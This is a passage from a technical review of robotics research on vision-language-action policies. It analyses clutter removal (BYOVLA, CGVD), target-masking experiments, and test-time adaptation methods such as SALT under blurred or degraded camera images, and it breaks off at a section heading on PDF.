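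Small differences in the OpenVLA columns mean little, because BYOVLA also raised OpenVLA's success by 13.3 points when Guo and colleagues changed only the wording of the instruction. Perhaps a less cluttered image makes a confusing instruction easier to follow, or the scores vary a lot between runs. For π0, BYOVLA changed success by at most 1.8 points in the nine tests with undamaged images, so its 22.3-point gain with dead pixels is probably real.

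That gain is surprising for a method meant to remove clutter. It may have come from the editor replacing speckled regions with smooth ones, which left less of the image damaged. The sensitivity test could have made these edits more likely, because blurring a speckled object removes many of its specks, and this may change the policy's actions enough to exceed the threshold. π0 still failed in more than half of the episodes, which fits with BYOVLA leaving the target speckled.

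Blur should have the opposite effect on the test. Blurring an already blurred object changes it very little, so the predicted movements would hardly shift and every object could fall below the threshold. BYOVLA would then leave all the clutter in place. Guo and colleagues' blur was too mild to check this, since π0 lost only 2.3 points under it.

Image damage should also affect the two models that find the clutter. GPT-4o may misname or overlook objects in a noisy first image, and Grounded-SAM2 may miss them or outline them incorrectly. If the damage begins partway through the task, GPT-4o's list is unaffected, but the segmentation model has to work on damaged frames from then on.

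Neither Hancock and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues separately tested the effects of errors by GPT-4o, errors in segmentation, a misleading sensitivity test and the policy's own trouble with a damaged target, so the success rates in the table combine all four. Guo and colleagues also ran BYOVLA on a real arm, but they analysed its failures together with those of plain π0 because the two behaved similarly. Under image noise, both had trouble identifying the object to grasp. To separate the causes, one could find the irrelevant regions in a clean copy of each simulated image and apply the edits to the damaged one. If success rose, errors in finding those regions would be part of the problem.

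## Removing clutter, and what happens when the mask is wrong: CGVD and VLA-Trace

BYOVLA uses a vision-language model to choose what to delete, so one wrong name can erase the robot's target from the image. Concept-Gated Visual Distillation (CGVD), by Song and colleagues, instead identifies the needed objects from the written instruction, protects them, and paints over the clutter around them. It requires no training and works with a frozen policy.

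### From the instruction to a cleaned image

For "put spoon on towel", a rule-based parser extracts the target (the spoon) and the anchor (the towel), which form the safe set together with the robot. The distractor set lists kinds of object that may appear as clutter, such as a spatula, a fork or a knife. The instruction doesn't mention the clutter, so the method relies on this list to identify it, and an object that matches no entry stays in the image.

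SAM 3, a segmentation model, then searches the first camera image for each name on both lists. It handles each name separately, so it may mark the same spatula as a spoon with confidence 0.6 and as a spatula with confidence 0.9. CGVD uses such conflicts to find the real target. For every object marked as the target, it computes

genuineness = confidence as target − highest confidence as an overlapping distractor

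and then scores each connected region of the target mask:

score = (1 + genuineness) × confidence as target

In this example from Song and colleagues, the spatula has a genuineness of −0.3 and a score of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Suppose the real spoon gets 0.8 as a spoon and 0.3 as a fork. Its genuineness is then 0.5 and its score is 1.2. Only the highest-scoring region keeps its protection, so CGVD protects the spoon and not the spatula.

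The same rule can delete the target if SAM 3 misidentifies it. If SAM 3 gives the real spoon 0.4 as a spoon and 0.6 as a fork, the spoon's score is only 0.32, so CGVD protects the spatula and erases the spoon. Song and colleagues describe the target as excluded from deletion by design, but this protects only the object that SAM 3 identifies as the target. In a task with two targets, such as putting both moka pots on the stove, CGVD would protect only one pot. The other would be erased if it matched anything on the distractor list.

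CGVD next enlarges the distractor mask slightly and the safe mask by at least as much, then subtracts the safe mask from the distractor mask. Where a fork touches the spoon, this keeps the whole spoon in the image, along with a strip of the fork.

Once per episode, CGVD uses LaMa, an inpainting network, to fill the erased regions with plausible tabletop, and stores the result. LaMa also paints out the robot, which would otherwise still appear in its old position after it moved. At each later step, CGVD pastes the stored background over the erased regions of the live image, softens the edges and puts the robot's live pixels back on top.

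Song and colleagues acknowledge that the stored background stops matching the scene if a distractor moves. CGVD restores the robot's pixels, but they describe no such step for an object the robot is carrying, so a spoon in the gripper might vanish from the image as it passes over a spot where CGVD had erased a fork.

### Results with lookalikes and with a carrot

Song and colleagues tested CGVD in SimplerEnv, a simulator built to predict how policies perform on real robots, with a WidowX arm and one fixed camera. They put CGVD in front of two frozen policies, π0 and GR00T, on two tasks: placing a spoon on a towel and placing a carrot on a plate. They added up to 18 distractors, which either resembled the target or were unrelated to it. They ran 200 episodes per condition, using the same random seeds with and without CGVD.

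With 18 objects resembling the spoon, π0 succeeded in 43.0% of episodes without CGVD and 77.5% with it. The difference is 69 successes in 200 episodes, far more than chance would produce. In a related test with the instruction "put green spoon on towel" and no distractors, π0 succeeded in 86% of episodes. If π0 would do about as well on the main test without distractors, CGVD recovered about 80% of the success rate lost to them.

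On the carrot task, CGVD consistently did worse than no remedy. The frozen policies improved slightly with a moderate number of distractors, then got worse as more were added. Song and colleagues think this is because the policies learned from scenes full of objects, and they add that the inpainting sometimes distorts the scene. Hancock and colleagues similarly explained Octo's trouble with over-edited images. CGVD has no equivalent of BYOVLA's sensitivity test, so it also erases harmless clutter.

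The third set of tests used distractors of the same kind and shape as the target that differed in colour or another property. Song and colleagues tried a short instruction ("green spoon") and a longer one ("spoon with green handle"). The table shows success rates (%).

| Lookalikes | Short instruction, π0 | Short, with CGVD | Long instruction, π0 | Long, with CGVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 90 | 85 | 87 |
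| 1 | 80 | 78 | 74 | 69 |
| 2 | 73 | 87 | 69 | 77 |
| 3 | 68 | 75 | 64 | 74 |
| 4 | 75 | 87 | 57 | 73 |

With a single lookalike, CGVD lowered success by 2 points in one case and 5 in the other. The standard error of each difference is between 4 and 5 points, so CGVD may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. With four lookalikes, it raised success by 12 and 16 points. With the short instruction, its success rate went from 78% to 87%, then 75%, then 87% as the number of lookalikes grew. Swings that large suggest the particular objects and their positions mattered as much as their number.

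### What the ablations say about mask errors

Song and colleagues tested π0 with 18 lookalikes, removing parts of CGVD one at a time. When they filled the erased regions with the image's mean colour instead of LaMa's texture, success fell from 77.5% to 56.5%. About 60% of CGVD's gain therefore depended on a convincing fill. Removing the step that restores the robot's pixels lowered success to 73.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

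Without the target check, success was 65.0%. According to Song and colleagues, the segmentation model confused the spoon with its lookalikes, and CGVD erased genuine targets. Their formulas imply a different error. Without the check, everything SAM 3 marks as a spoon joins the safe set, including the spatula. CGVD then keeps the real spoon as long as SAM 3 recognises it as a spoon at all, but it also keeps lookalikes it should have removed. These remaining distractors probably account for most of the 12.5-point drop.

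If so, the target check removes more lookalikes, but because it protects only one region, it also introduces a risk of protecting the wrong one. In this test, the benefit outweighed the harm. Song and colleagues don't report how often CGVD erased the spoon, so the size of the risk is unknown.

### The delay

CGVD takes 4.9 seconds before the first movement, mostly for segmentation and inpainting. Each policy call then takes 421 ms instead of 317 ms. In an episode with 20 replans, the initial pause and slower calls together add about 7 seconds. The pause alone would add more than a quarter to the roughly 17 seconds the arm spends moving in the drawer task described earlier, though Song and colleagues call the pause negligible beside movement time.

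The 421 ms may also underestimate the time needed on a physical robot, because the simulator supplied an exact outline of the arm in these tests. Song and colleagues suggest using SAM 3 to outline the arm on a real robot, and the model would have to find the arm again as it moved.

### Erasing the wrong region on purpose

Song and colleagues could not control when their mask went wrong, but in *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) deliberately erased chosen regions to learn what policies depend on. They used exact outlines from the simulator to edit every camera image throughout each LIBERO episode, leaving the task and the policy unchanged. In effect, they simulated a mask that is wrong for the whole episode. CGVD would behave similarly after a mistake in the first frame, because it reuses its masks until the episode ends.

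The experiments used three fills for the erased region. Filling it with the surrounding background colour removes the object and most of its edges. A black fill leaves the object's silhouette, and a mosaic of coarse blocks also keeps its rough position and colour. The table gives average success (%) over four LIBERO suites, using the background-colour fill except in the last row, where the background itself is black. OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements.

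| Erased region | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 69.5 | 96.2 | 97.5 |
| Target object | 10.2 | 21.8 | 36.0 | 76.1 |
| Gripper | 33.7 | 17.2 | 93.1 | 94.9 |
| Arm without gripper | 79.7 | 23.0 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| Arm and gripper | 30.4 | 0.1 | 77.9 | 60.8 |
| Background | 61.4 | 39.5 | 69.2 | 93.1 |

Erasing the target lowered π0.5's success rate by 76 points. On LIBERO-10, the model failed every attempt at all ten tasks. The success rate fell by 48 points for OpenVLA and 60 for OpenVLA-OFT, but only 21 for X-VLA.

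On LIBERO-Object, where the robot must put a particular grocery item in a basket, X-VLA succeeded in 94.2% of episodes with the item erased from every view. In one LIBERO-10 task, OpenVLA-OFT put a book in a caddy on every attempt with the book erased, but it failed nearly all attempts at the other nine tasks. The most likely explanation is that these policies had memorised roughly where the objects start, since LIBERO varies the positions only a little. Some trace of the object may also have remained in the edited images.

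A policy can't rely on memory in an unfamiliar scene, so LIBERO probably underestimates how much deleting the target hurts performance. This is consistent with X-VLA's results in SimplerEnv, where erasing the target with background colour lowered success from 79.2% to 27.1%.

Some policies depend more than others on seeing the robot's body. OpenVLA almost never succeeded without a view of the arm and gripper, while π0.5 needed to see the gripper but hardly the rest of the arm. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 3 points when the gripper disappeared, perhaps because it also receives the robot's joint readings, but X-VLA lost about as little without those readings. Restoring the robot's pixels, as CGVD does, is therefore a sensible precaution for a system meant to work with any policy, even though it made little measurable difference with π0.

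These comparisons are more reliable within a column than between columns. With nothing erased, π0.5 scored 75.0% on LIBERO-10 in the masking experiment but 93.5% in another experiment by Shi and colleagues, so its baseline depends on details of the setup.

### Why a convincing fill makes a mistake worse

With the target erased, π0.5 succeeded in 10.2% of episodes when the fill matched the background, 40.8% when it was black and 57.5% when it was a mosaic. A black patch hides what the object is but still shows where it is, which may be enough for a policy that only has to reach the right spot.

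CGVD's ablation gave the opposite ranking, with LaMa's realistic texture beating a plain colour by 21 points. The two results are compatible because they concern different objects. A seamless fill is best for a fork that should disappear, since it leaves nothing to distract the policy. But if the mask covers the spoon, the same fill removes every trace of it. Better inpainting therefore helps more when the mask is correct and does more harm when it is wrong.

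Shi and colleagues used a background-colour fill, which only approximates what an inpainting network such as LaMa would produce. LaMa would probably hide a deleted spoon at least as well.

### Whether policies rely on the background

Blacking out the background lowered average success by 25 percentage points for π0.5, 30 for OpenVLA and 27 for OpenVLA-OFT, but only 4 for X-VLA. The drop varied widely between tasks. π0.5's success fell from 64% to 0% on turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, but only from 76% to 52% on putting two mugs on their plates.

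These losses could come from the unfamiliar look of the images, since a robot and two mugs on black are unlike anything in the training data, so they don't prove that the policies used information in the background. ACO-MoE's controllers, which learned from foregrounds on black, didn't have this problem. With a mosaic background, which keeps the rough layout and colours, π0.5 lost about 8 points, OpenVLA 3 and OpenVLA-OFT 5. The policies evidently need little background detail, but they seem to need a picture that still looks like a room with a table.

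In LIBERO, Shi and colleagues' "background" mask includes the table top and every object that is not part of the task. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, instead count tables and racks as part of the task, and only things like wall colours, reflections and distractors as irrelevant. Their definition suits clutter removal better, because CGVD replaces clutter such as a fork with more table surface and leaves the table in place.

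They measured how far π0.5 relies on irrelevant regions by blurring random patches of an image 100 times and recording how much the predicted action changed. They then calculated what share of the most influential patches lay in irrelevant regions. Across 41 simulated tasks, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with success, so π0.5 tended to do worse on tasks where irrelevant regions influenced it more. The correlation doesn't show that the influence caused the failures, because unfamiliar tasks could both lower success and scatter the policy's sensitivity over the image. π0.5 succeeded 59% of the time on the 18 tasks it had been fine-tuned on and 24% of the time on the other 23.

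A second experiment added Gaussian noise only to the irrelevant regions, and the predicted actions barely changed (mean squared error 0.002). However, the 200 episodes tested were the 5% in which noise over the whole image had disturbed the policy least, so a small effect was almost guaranteed. The test also measured predicted actions, not task success. It therefore provides little evidence on whether damage confined to the background is harmless, and none on whether removing that background would help. The blurring method is also too slow to guide a mask during a task, since it takes 5.2 seconds to analyse one image.

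### Deleting a needed object against leaving a distractor

Deleting the target object reduces a policy's performance far more than leaving a single distractor in the image. Erasing the target lowered π0.5's performance on LIBERO by 76 points. In Song and colleagues' tests, one lookalike spoon lowered π0's performance by 6 to 11 points, and in Guo and colleagues' tests, three irrelevant objects lowered it by only 2.9.

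Many distractors together can do comparable damage. With 18 lookalikes, π0's success rate was about 43 points below the 86% it reached without any. How often a clutter remover can delete the spoon and still help therefore depends on the scene. Suppose a correct mask returns π0 to its score without distractors, and deleting the spoon always causes failure. With 18 lookalikes, CGVD would break even if it deleted the spoon in 1 − 43/86, or half, of all episodes. With one lookalike, it would break even at 1 − 80/86, or 7%, for the short instruction and at 13% for the long one. A segmentation error rate that hardly matters on a crowded table could therefore cancel the benefit on a nearly tidy one. This may be why CGVD did not help with a single lookalike, though that result could also be due to chance.

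A clutter remover should therefore leave an object in the image when the identification is uncertain, and it should require more certainty before erasing anything when there is little clutter. CGVD does the first by keeping a wide buffer around the target, but it cannot adjust to the amount of clutter, because it erases whatever matches its list, whether it finds one fork or eighteen.

The ranking of the two errors is more certain than the break-even rates. The figures for a deleted target come mainly from π0.5 and its peers on LIBERO, while those for remaining distractors come from π0 on a different simulated arm. No experiment here produced both errors with the same policy in the same scenes, and all of them used simulation. Shi and colleagues also erased the target from every camera, and Song and colleagues used only one camera. Neither study tested a mask that fails only in the fixed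 camera's view on a robot that also has a wrist camera, which might show the policy enough to find the spoon.

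## Updating the policy from its own earlier plan: SALT

Restoring, masking and repainting change only the image, whereas test-time adaptation changes the policy. The approach began with image classifiers. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adjusted a classifier while it ran so that its predictions became more confident. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) let a control policy keep learning after deployment by predicting, from two successive images, which action the robot had taken between them.

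Neither method transfers easily to a frozen VLA policy. Hansen and colleagues had to train their policy on the prediction task beforehand, alongside the control task. Tent needs no special training, but it does need a probability for every possible answer, because it works by lowering the entropy of the predictions:

entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over all classes c

A classifier's prediction has an entropy of 0.69 if it gives two classes 50% each, and 0.06 if it gives them 99% and 1%. Pushing predictions towards lower entropy cut the error on a set of damaged photographs to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a method that only recomputed the network's normalisation statistics.

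Many VLA policies have no list of classes. SmolVLA, for example, uses flow matching to turn random noise into an action chunk over several steps. This defines a probability for each chunk, but according to *PolicyFlow* (2026) that probability is generally intractable for flow-based policies, so estimating entropy takes a lot of computation. Minimising the variance of the outputs instead can fail badly. In *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment* (2024), Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues tried this on a model that reads a digit from an image and outputs a number. The model's R² score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, fell from 0.41 to −685.

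Confidence can still be informative for policies that choose each action from a fixed set of tokens. In *Trust Your Instincts*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that such a policy succeeded more often on runs where it was more confident. However, confidence alone was not an adequate reward for training, and their method learns from batches of extra attempts, which a robot can't make mid-task. *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gets a signal within the episode by comparing the image a policy predicted with the one that later arrived, but this works only for policies that predict images.

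### The unexecuted plan as a target

Lee and colleagues' method, SALT (Self-supervised Adaptation from Leftover Trajectories), updates the policy using actions that it planned but the robot never executed. It needs only a policy that predicts action chunks and replans before finishing them. In their simulated tests, SmolVLA predicts 50 actions and the robot executes eight. The 42 leftover actions cover the same future moments as the first 42 actions of the next chunk. If the image blurs between the two predictions, the leftover actions still show what the policy planned from a clear image.

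In this invented example, a policy plans chunks of six actions, and each number is the gripper's planned sideways distance from a block. From a clear image, the policy plans distances of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 cm, ending directly over the block. The robot executes the first three, so the leftover is 2, 1 and 0. Then the image blurs, and the policy plans a new chunk of 1.5, 0, −1.5, −2, −2 and −2 cm for the next six moments, which would put the gripper 2 cm too far left.

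SALT compares the first three new values with the three left over from the previous chunk, and they are off by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 cm. It adjusts the policy to reduce these errors, then has the adjusted policy predict the whole chunk again from the same blurred image. The new chunk might be 1.8, 0.6, −0.6, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.8. The last three values had no target, but they improved too, because all six come from the same adjusted network. The robot executes the first three, and the last three become the target at the next replan.

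That second target is wrong by 0.8 cm. From the second damaged replan onwards, SALT learns from plans that the adjusted policy made from damaged images, so any error left by the first update can pass into the next target. The method depends on the first update removing enough of the error for later updates to build on.

### How the update works

For each update, SALT uses the training loss that the policy already had. Flow matching trains a network v to predict the direction between a real action chunk and random noise, and the policy generates a chunk by following that direction back from noise. SALT puts the leftover Y in place of the real chunk:

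loss = average over τ and ε of ‖M ⊙ (v(X, τ, image, joint state, instruction) − (ε − Y))‖², where X = (1 − τ)Y + τε

Here ε is random noise, and τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise is in the mixture X. M is a mask that removes positions with no leftover action. For example, if a leftover value is 2, the noise value is −1 and τ = 0.5, then the mixture is 0.5 and the correct direction is −1 − 2 = −3. If the network outputs −2, the squared error is 1. The network receives the damaged image when it makes this prediction, so reducing the loss teaches it to produce the old plan from the new, damaged view.

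Each update takes five gradient steps, and each step averages the loss over eight random draws of noise and τ. The steps change very little of the policy. In SmolVLA, they adjust 2,560 numbers out of 450 million parameters, all in the layers through which the action-producing part of the network attends to what the policy has seen and read. Lee and colleagues split each of the chosen weight matrices W into fixed directions U and V and a list of strengths σ, known as singular values, and let SALT rescale only the strengths:

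W(β) = U diag(σ × exp(β)) Vᵀ, with every β between −0.15 and 0.15

With β = 0, the matrix is unchanged. At the limits, a strength falls by 14% or rises by 16%. The bound keeps the policy close to its trained state but still allows abrupt changes. Lee and colleagues chose a learning rate at which five steps can move a scale from one limit to the other, so a single bad update could move it as far as the bound allows.

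*TTT-VLA* (2026) instead updates only a learned prompt, a small set of extra input vectors. This improved success in simulation, mostly by correcting the policy at a few critical points in a task. Like the method of Hansen and colleagues, it depends on a training task prepared before deployment.

SALT resets all its scales to zero at the start of every episode, so neither good nor bad updates carry over to the next attempt. In *Verify, Act, Distill*, Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026) keep what the policy learns. They let a partly trained SmolVLA attempt each task ten times with the help of a verifier, then train it on the plans from the successful attempts, including the actions it never executed. Afterwards, the policy succeeded in 70.6% of LIBERO episodes without the verifier, up from 54.1%. Unlike SALT, this method requires someone or something to report which attempts succeeded.

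### The gate

SALT has no information about when damage begins, so a gate decides when to start updating. The gate in LIBERO-MAX looked for specific faults, such as noise and black rectangles. SALT's gate only checks whether the policy's internal picture of the scene has changed unusually fast. At each replan, it compares every visual token with the same token at the preceding replan:

change = 1 − cosine similarity of the two tokens

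gate score = average over tokens of (change − usual change) / usual spread, with each token's value limited to between 0 and 10

If a token usually changes by 0.02 with a spread of 0.01 and now changes by 0.07, it contributes 5 to the average. When the average exceeds a threshold, SALT starts updating the policy and continues until the episode ends.

Lee and colleagues set the threshold from 20 normal runs on five tasks. They left out one task at a time, calculated the usual changes from the other four, and recorded the highest score in each run of the omitted task. The threshold is 0.9 times the largest of these scores. This is deliberately sensitive, since the normal run with that score would have triggered the gate. In the main test, the gate started updates in 26.5% of clean SmolVLA episodes.

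Those false alarms take extra time but barely reduce success. On clean images, SmolVLA succeeded in 71.5% of episodes without SALT and 70.5% with it, a difference of two episodes in 200. The old and new plans already agree closely on clear images, so an unnecessary update changes little.

With damaged images, the gate was accurate for SmolVLA. It fired at or after the start of the damage in 90.9% of episodes, nearly always at the first damaged replan, and before the damage began in another 9%. It missed one episode in 1,000.

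### Results in simulation

The main test used the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, with 20 episodes per task and condition. Motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, glass blur or fog degraded both camera feeds from a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through a normal run until the end. Lee and colleagues tested SmolVLA and GR00T N1.7. GR00T predicts only 16 actions and executes eight, which leaves eight.

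They compared SALT with two other ways of updating the policy. ActMAD, which Mirza, Jané Soneira and colleagues (2022) developed for vision models in general, records the mean and variance of the network's internal activations on clean images. During deployment, it adjusts the network until the activations on new images have similar means and variances. The other baseline, self-training, uses the same gate and updates as SALT, but its target is the chunk the policy has just predicted from the current image. The table shows success rates (%).

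| Images | SmolVLA, frozen | ActMAD | Self-training | SALT | GR00T, frozen | ActMAD | Self-training | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.5 | 74.5 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Motion blur | 63.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 25.0 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 41.5 | 55.5 |
| Zoom blur | 29.0 | 31.0 | 26.5 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 63.5 |
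| Glass blur | 56.5 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 32.5 | 54.0 |
| Fog | 46.0 | 48.5 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 78.5 |
| Average, damaged | 43.9 | 44.5 | 42.9 | 53.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 56.8 | 66.0 |

SALT raised average success under damage by 9.3 points for SmolVLA and 7.3 points for GR00T. Each average covers 1,000 episodes, so neither gain is likely to be due to chance. SALT recovered about a third of the success each policy had lost to the damage, leaving SmolVLA 18 points and GR00T 16 points below their clean scores. The gains were largest where the frozen policy had lost most. Bidirectional decoding, which selects among 16 sampled chunks without changing the policy, reached 46.0% with SmolVLA and 63.1% with GR00T.

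Self-training made both policies slightly worse on average. This shows that gradient steps alone don't help, because the policy's current prediction contains the error that the update is supposed to fix.

ActMAD gained less than 2 points with either policy, although its developers had used it successfully to adapt an object detector to fog. One likely reason is that, in Lee and colleagues' test, it compared the last eight frames with statistics from ten tasks. Those frames differ from the statistics partly because of the blur and partly because they show only one table, and ActMAD cannot tell the two causes apart. It was also sensitive to its settings. The learning rate that suited SmolVLA made GR00T fail every clean episode, so Lee and colleagues used one 100 times smaller.

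On the three other LIBERO suites tested, which have shorter tasks, SALT raised SmolVLA's average success rate on damaged images from 74.3% to 79.4% and GR00T's from 87.6% to 89.8%, but it lowered success under some types of damage. On LIBERO-Spatial with Gaussian blur, SALT lowered GR00T's success rate from 87.0% to 81.0%, or 12 fewer successes in 200 episodes. SmolVLA also did slightly worse with SALT on LIBERO-Object under motion blur, glass blur and fog, where the frozen policy was within a percentage point of its success rate on clean images.

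A leftover plan is never perfect, because the policy made it from an earlier image. When the damage hardly disturbs the policy, a new prediction from the damaged image may be better than the old plan, and updating the policy toward the old plan then makes it worse. This could explain why the losses occurred where the frozen policies were still doing well, though each loss is small enough that some could be due to chance.

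### Which features of the old plan matter

Lee and colleagues tested how good a target the leftover part of the earlier plan is when the damage begins. At 1,000 such moments, they measured its distance from the chunk the policy would have predicted from a clean image. The median distance was 0.643 for the leftover and 1.294 for the chunk predicted from the damaged image. Under Gaussian blur, one update cut SmolVLA's median distance from the clean prediction from 1.786 to 1.171, leaving about two thirds of the error.

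They then replaced the leftover with other targets and kept everything else the same:

| Target for the update (SmolVLA) | Success under damage |
|---|---|
| No update | 43.9% |
| Plan from another normal episode of the same task | about 43% |
| Previous chunk with its actions in shuffled order | about 41% |
| Leftover, correctly aligned | 53.2% |
| Policy's own prediction from the clean image | 56.9% |

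Shifting the leftover by just four actions, a fifth of a second in a simulator that executes 20 actions per second, also reduced success to the level of the frozen policy. The target therefore has to match the current attempt at the current moment, and a plausible plan for the same task is not enough. Using only the first 16 of the 42 leftover actions worked about as well as using all of them, but shorter targets worked less well.

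The bottom row uses the best target a clean image can provide, which a working robot wouldn't have. This recovered less than half of the lost success, reaching only 56.9%, compared with 71.5% on undegraded input. Better targets could therefore add only about 4 points to SALT, and the rest of the loss must come from the update itself, perhaps because five steps on a few bounded scales can't compensate for severe blur.

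SALT improves success only when each update builds on the one before, so continuing to update matters as much as the target. With a single update, made when the gate fired, SmolVLA succeeded in 45.5% of episodes with degraded camera input. With an update at every replan but the original weights restored each time, it succeeded in 45.0%.

Skipping only the update at the first damaged replan gave 48.9%, so that update accounts for roughly half of the gain. The other half is harder to explain, because without the first update the targets come almost entirely from plans made after the damage began, and learning from damaged predictions didn't help in self-training. One difference from self-training is that the leftover comes from one replan earlier, when the arm had drifted less from where it should be. Making each plan agree with the previous one may also help in itself. That would fit with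 the small gain from bidirectional decoding, which also favours chunks that agree with the previous plan.

Lee and colleagues do not compare SALT with having the robot ignore the damaged image and carry out the leftover actions from its old plan. For SmolVLA, the leftover actions would last 42 steps. When the damage began halfway through the task, episodes with SALT continued for about 28 more replans, or more than 220 steps, so the old plan would run out long before the task was finished. Still, 42 steps may be enough to complete a grasp already under way, and the comparison would show how much of SALT's benefit requires changing the policy.

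### Trials on a robot

In the real-world tests, Lee and colleagues used a small SO-101 arm and a SmolVLA they had fine-tuned on three tasks. The arm had to put two toy cats in separate cups, put a block in a drawer and close it, or stack one block on another and put a third in a cup. About 30% of the way through each attempt, the researchers blurred the camera images or added fog in software, switched off the room lights, or covered the overhead camera with a mesh. They ran 20 trials for each combination of task, condition and method.

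The main measure was a progress score that gives credit for completed parts of a task. In the drawer task, touching the block earns 0.3, placing it in the drawer another 0.3 and closing the drawer 0.4. SALT raised average progress from 0.46 to 0.61 under the software damage and from 0.51 to 0.62 under the physical changes. The rate of full success was much lower, and the table gives the number of successes out of 20.

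| Condition | Cats in cups, frozen / SALT | Block in drawer, frozen / SALT | Stacking, frozen / SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 16 / not reported | 10 / not reported | 4 / not reported |
| Gaussian blur | 2 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Fog | 0 / 0 | 3 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| Lights off | 1 / 3 | 9 / 14 | 0 / 0 |
| Covered camera | 1 / 5 | 5 / 8 | 0 / 1 |

Across all twelve disturbed cells, the frozen policy succeeded in 21 of 240 trials, self-training in 18, ActMAD in 23, and SALT in 47. SALT's improvement is real, but it still failed about four times out of five, which is too often for a usable robot, and it never completed the task in five of the cells.

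The results look better by progress score than by success count because the score gives credit for partly finished tasks. Some of that credit may come from before the damage began, when the arm could already have touched the first object. Lee and colleagues prefer the progress score because complete successes on the stacking task were too rare to separate the methods. The policy struggled with that task even with clean images, so the task provides little evidence for or against adaptation.

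The individual cells are noisy. On the drawer task with the lights off, SALT succeeded in 14 trials, more than the frozen policy's 10 with the lights on. With 20 trials, a difference of four successes could easily be chance. The frozen policy succeeded 9 times with the lights off, so switching them off seems to have done little harm on this task.

These physical trials are good evidence that the method does not depend on a particular kind of simulated damage. A restorer such as CRT must first be trained on examples of damage, whereas SALT received no examples of darkness or of a mesh over the lens. But the arm paused for three seconds while the operator made each change, and the objects stayed where they were, so the old plan was still valid when the arm moved again.

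### When the old plan is missing or wrong

If the camera is dirty before the task starts, SALT has no plan from a clean image to learn from. Lee and colleagues tested this by damaging the images from the first replan onward and updating the policy at every later one. SmolVLA succeeded in 32.5% of episodes without SALT and 32.9% with it. When the damage began a tenth of the way through the task, SALT raised success from 33.5% to 50.0%. The method therefore suits a lens that gets splashed during the task, but not one that was dirty from the start.

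The gain also depends on how much time SALT has to act. When the damage started three quarters of the way through the task, the gain was 8.6 points, about half as much as when the damage began early.

The gate detects sudden changes between two replans, so it works poorly when damage builds up slowly. For blur or fog that grew to full strength over eight replans, Lee and colleagues instead updated at every replan, and success rose from 37.6% to 46.0%. They also updated at every replan for damage that cleared after eight replans, because the gate cannot switch off, and success rose from 57.2% to 64.9%.

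The gate was also less reliable with GR00T. It never fired in 246 of 1,000 damaged episodes, mostly ones with motion blur or fog. With motion blur, it fired after the damage began in only 31.5% of episodes. These misses did little harm, because GR00T tolerates both conditions well. The frozen policy lost 5 points with motion blur and 3.5 with fog, compared with 28 to 42 for the three kinds of blur that the gate usually caught. The gate's misses and GR00T's tolerance may be linked, since damage that barely changes the policy's visual tokens probably affects its actions less. This pattern may not hold for other policies.

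A changed scene is more dangerous for SALT than a blur that the gate misses. If someone moves the block while the arm is approaching it, the old plan leads to where the block used to be. The images are clear and the new plan is correct, but the move may change the visual tokens enough to set off the gate, which can't distinguish a moved object from a damaged image. SALT would then train the policy to follow the old plan and ignore what the camera shows. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that leftover supervision can't correct for moved objects or changed goals, but they did not test how much harm it does in these cases. Tests using the moved-target events in LIBERO-MAX could measure this.

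The same weakness applies to a plan that was already wrong before the image deteriorated. SALT has no independent check on its target, and each update affects the actions that produce the next image and the next target. *VANE* (2026) handles this feedback by updating a separate copy of the adjustable parameters and validating the updates against future observations before the robot uses them. It learns by predicting future image features instead of matching an old action plan. Errors also accumulate over many updates in image classification, and *Covariance-aware Scoring* (2026) lists methods that limit them by filtering the training samples or restricting the updates. SALT relies on its bounded scales and its reset after every episode, which limit the damage but do not detect it.

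### Waiting for the update

When SALT updates the policy at a replan, it predicts a provisional chunk, runs the five gradient steps and predicts the chunk again. For SmolVLA on an H200, a data-centre GPU, these stages take about 144, 269 and 143 ms. They make up nearly all of the 559 ms mentioned earlier, while the frozen policy takes 135 ms. GR00T takes 724 ms with the update and 140 ms without it. The robot executes nothing new until the update has finished.

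In the drawer task, the damage began at the sixth of about 20 replans in a normal run, so SALT would update around 14 times. On hardware as fast as the H200, these updates would add about 6 seconds of standing still to roughly 17 seconds of movement. A smaller computer mounted on the robot would probably take longer.

The gate's main purpose is to save this time. Without it, SmolVLA updated at almost every replan, and the average replan took 4.2 times as long as with the frozen policy. With the gate, the average replan took 1.5 times as long in clean episodes and 2.9 times as long in damaged ones. The gate did not improve success under damage, which was 53.2% with it and 54.5% without it, and clean success differed by only one point. A robot with computing power to spare could therefore leave the gate out, and would then also respond to damage that arrives gradually.

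## Adapting from feedback on earlier actions: PDF and a world-model planner

SALT trains the policy on a plan that the robot never carried out, without evidence that the plan would have worked. Two other methods learn from what happened after the robot acted. Perturbation learning with Delayed Feedback (PDF) uses the outcome of a whole attempt, while Optimistic Test-Time Adaptation (OpTTA) uses the camera image that arrives after each short movement.

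### PDF: voting over altered copies of the image

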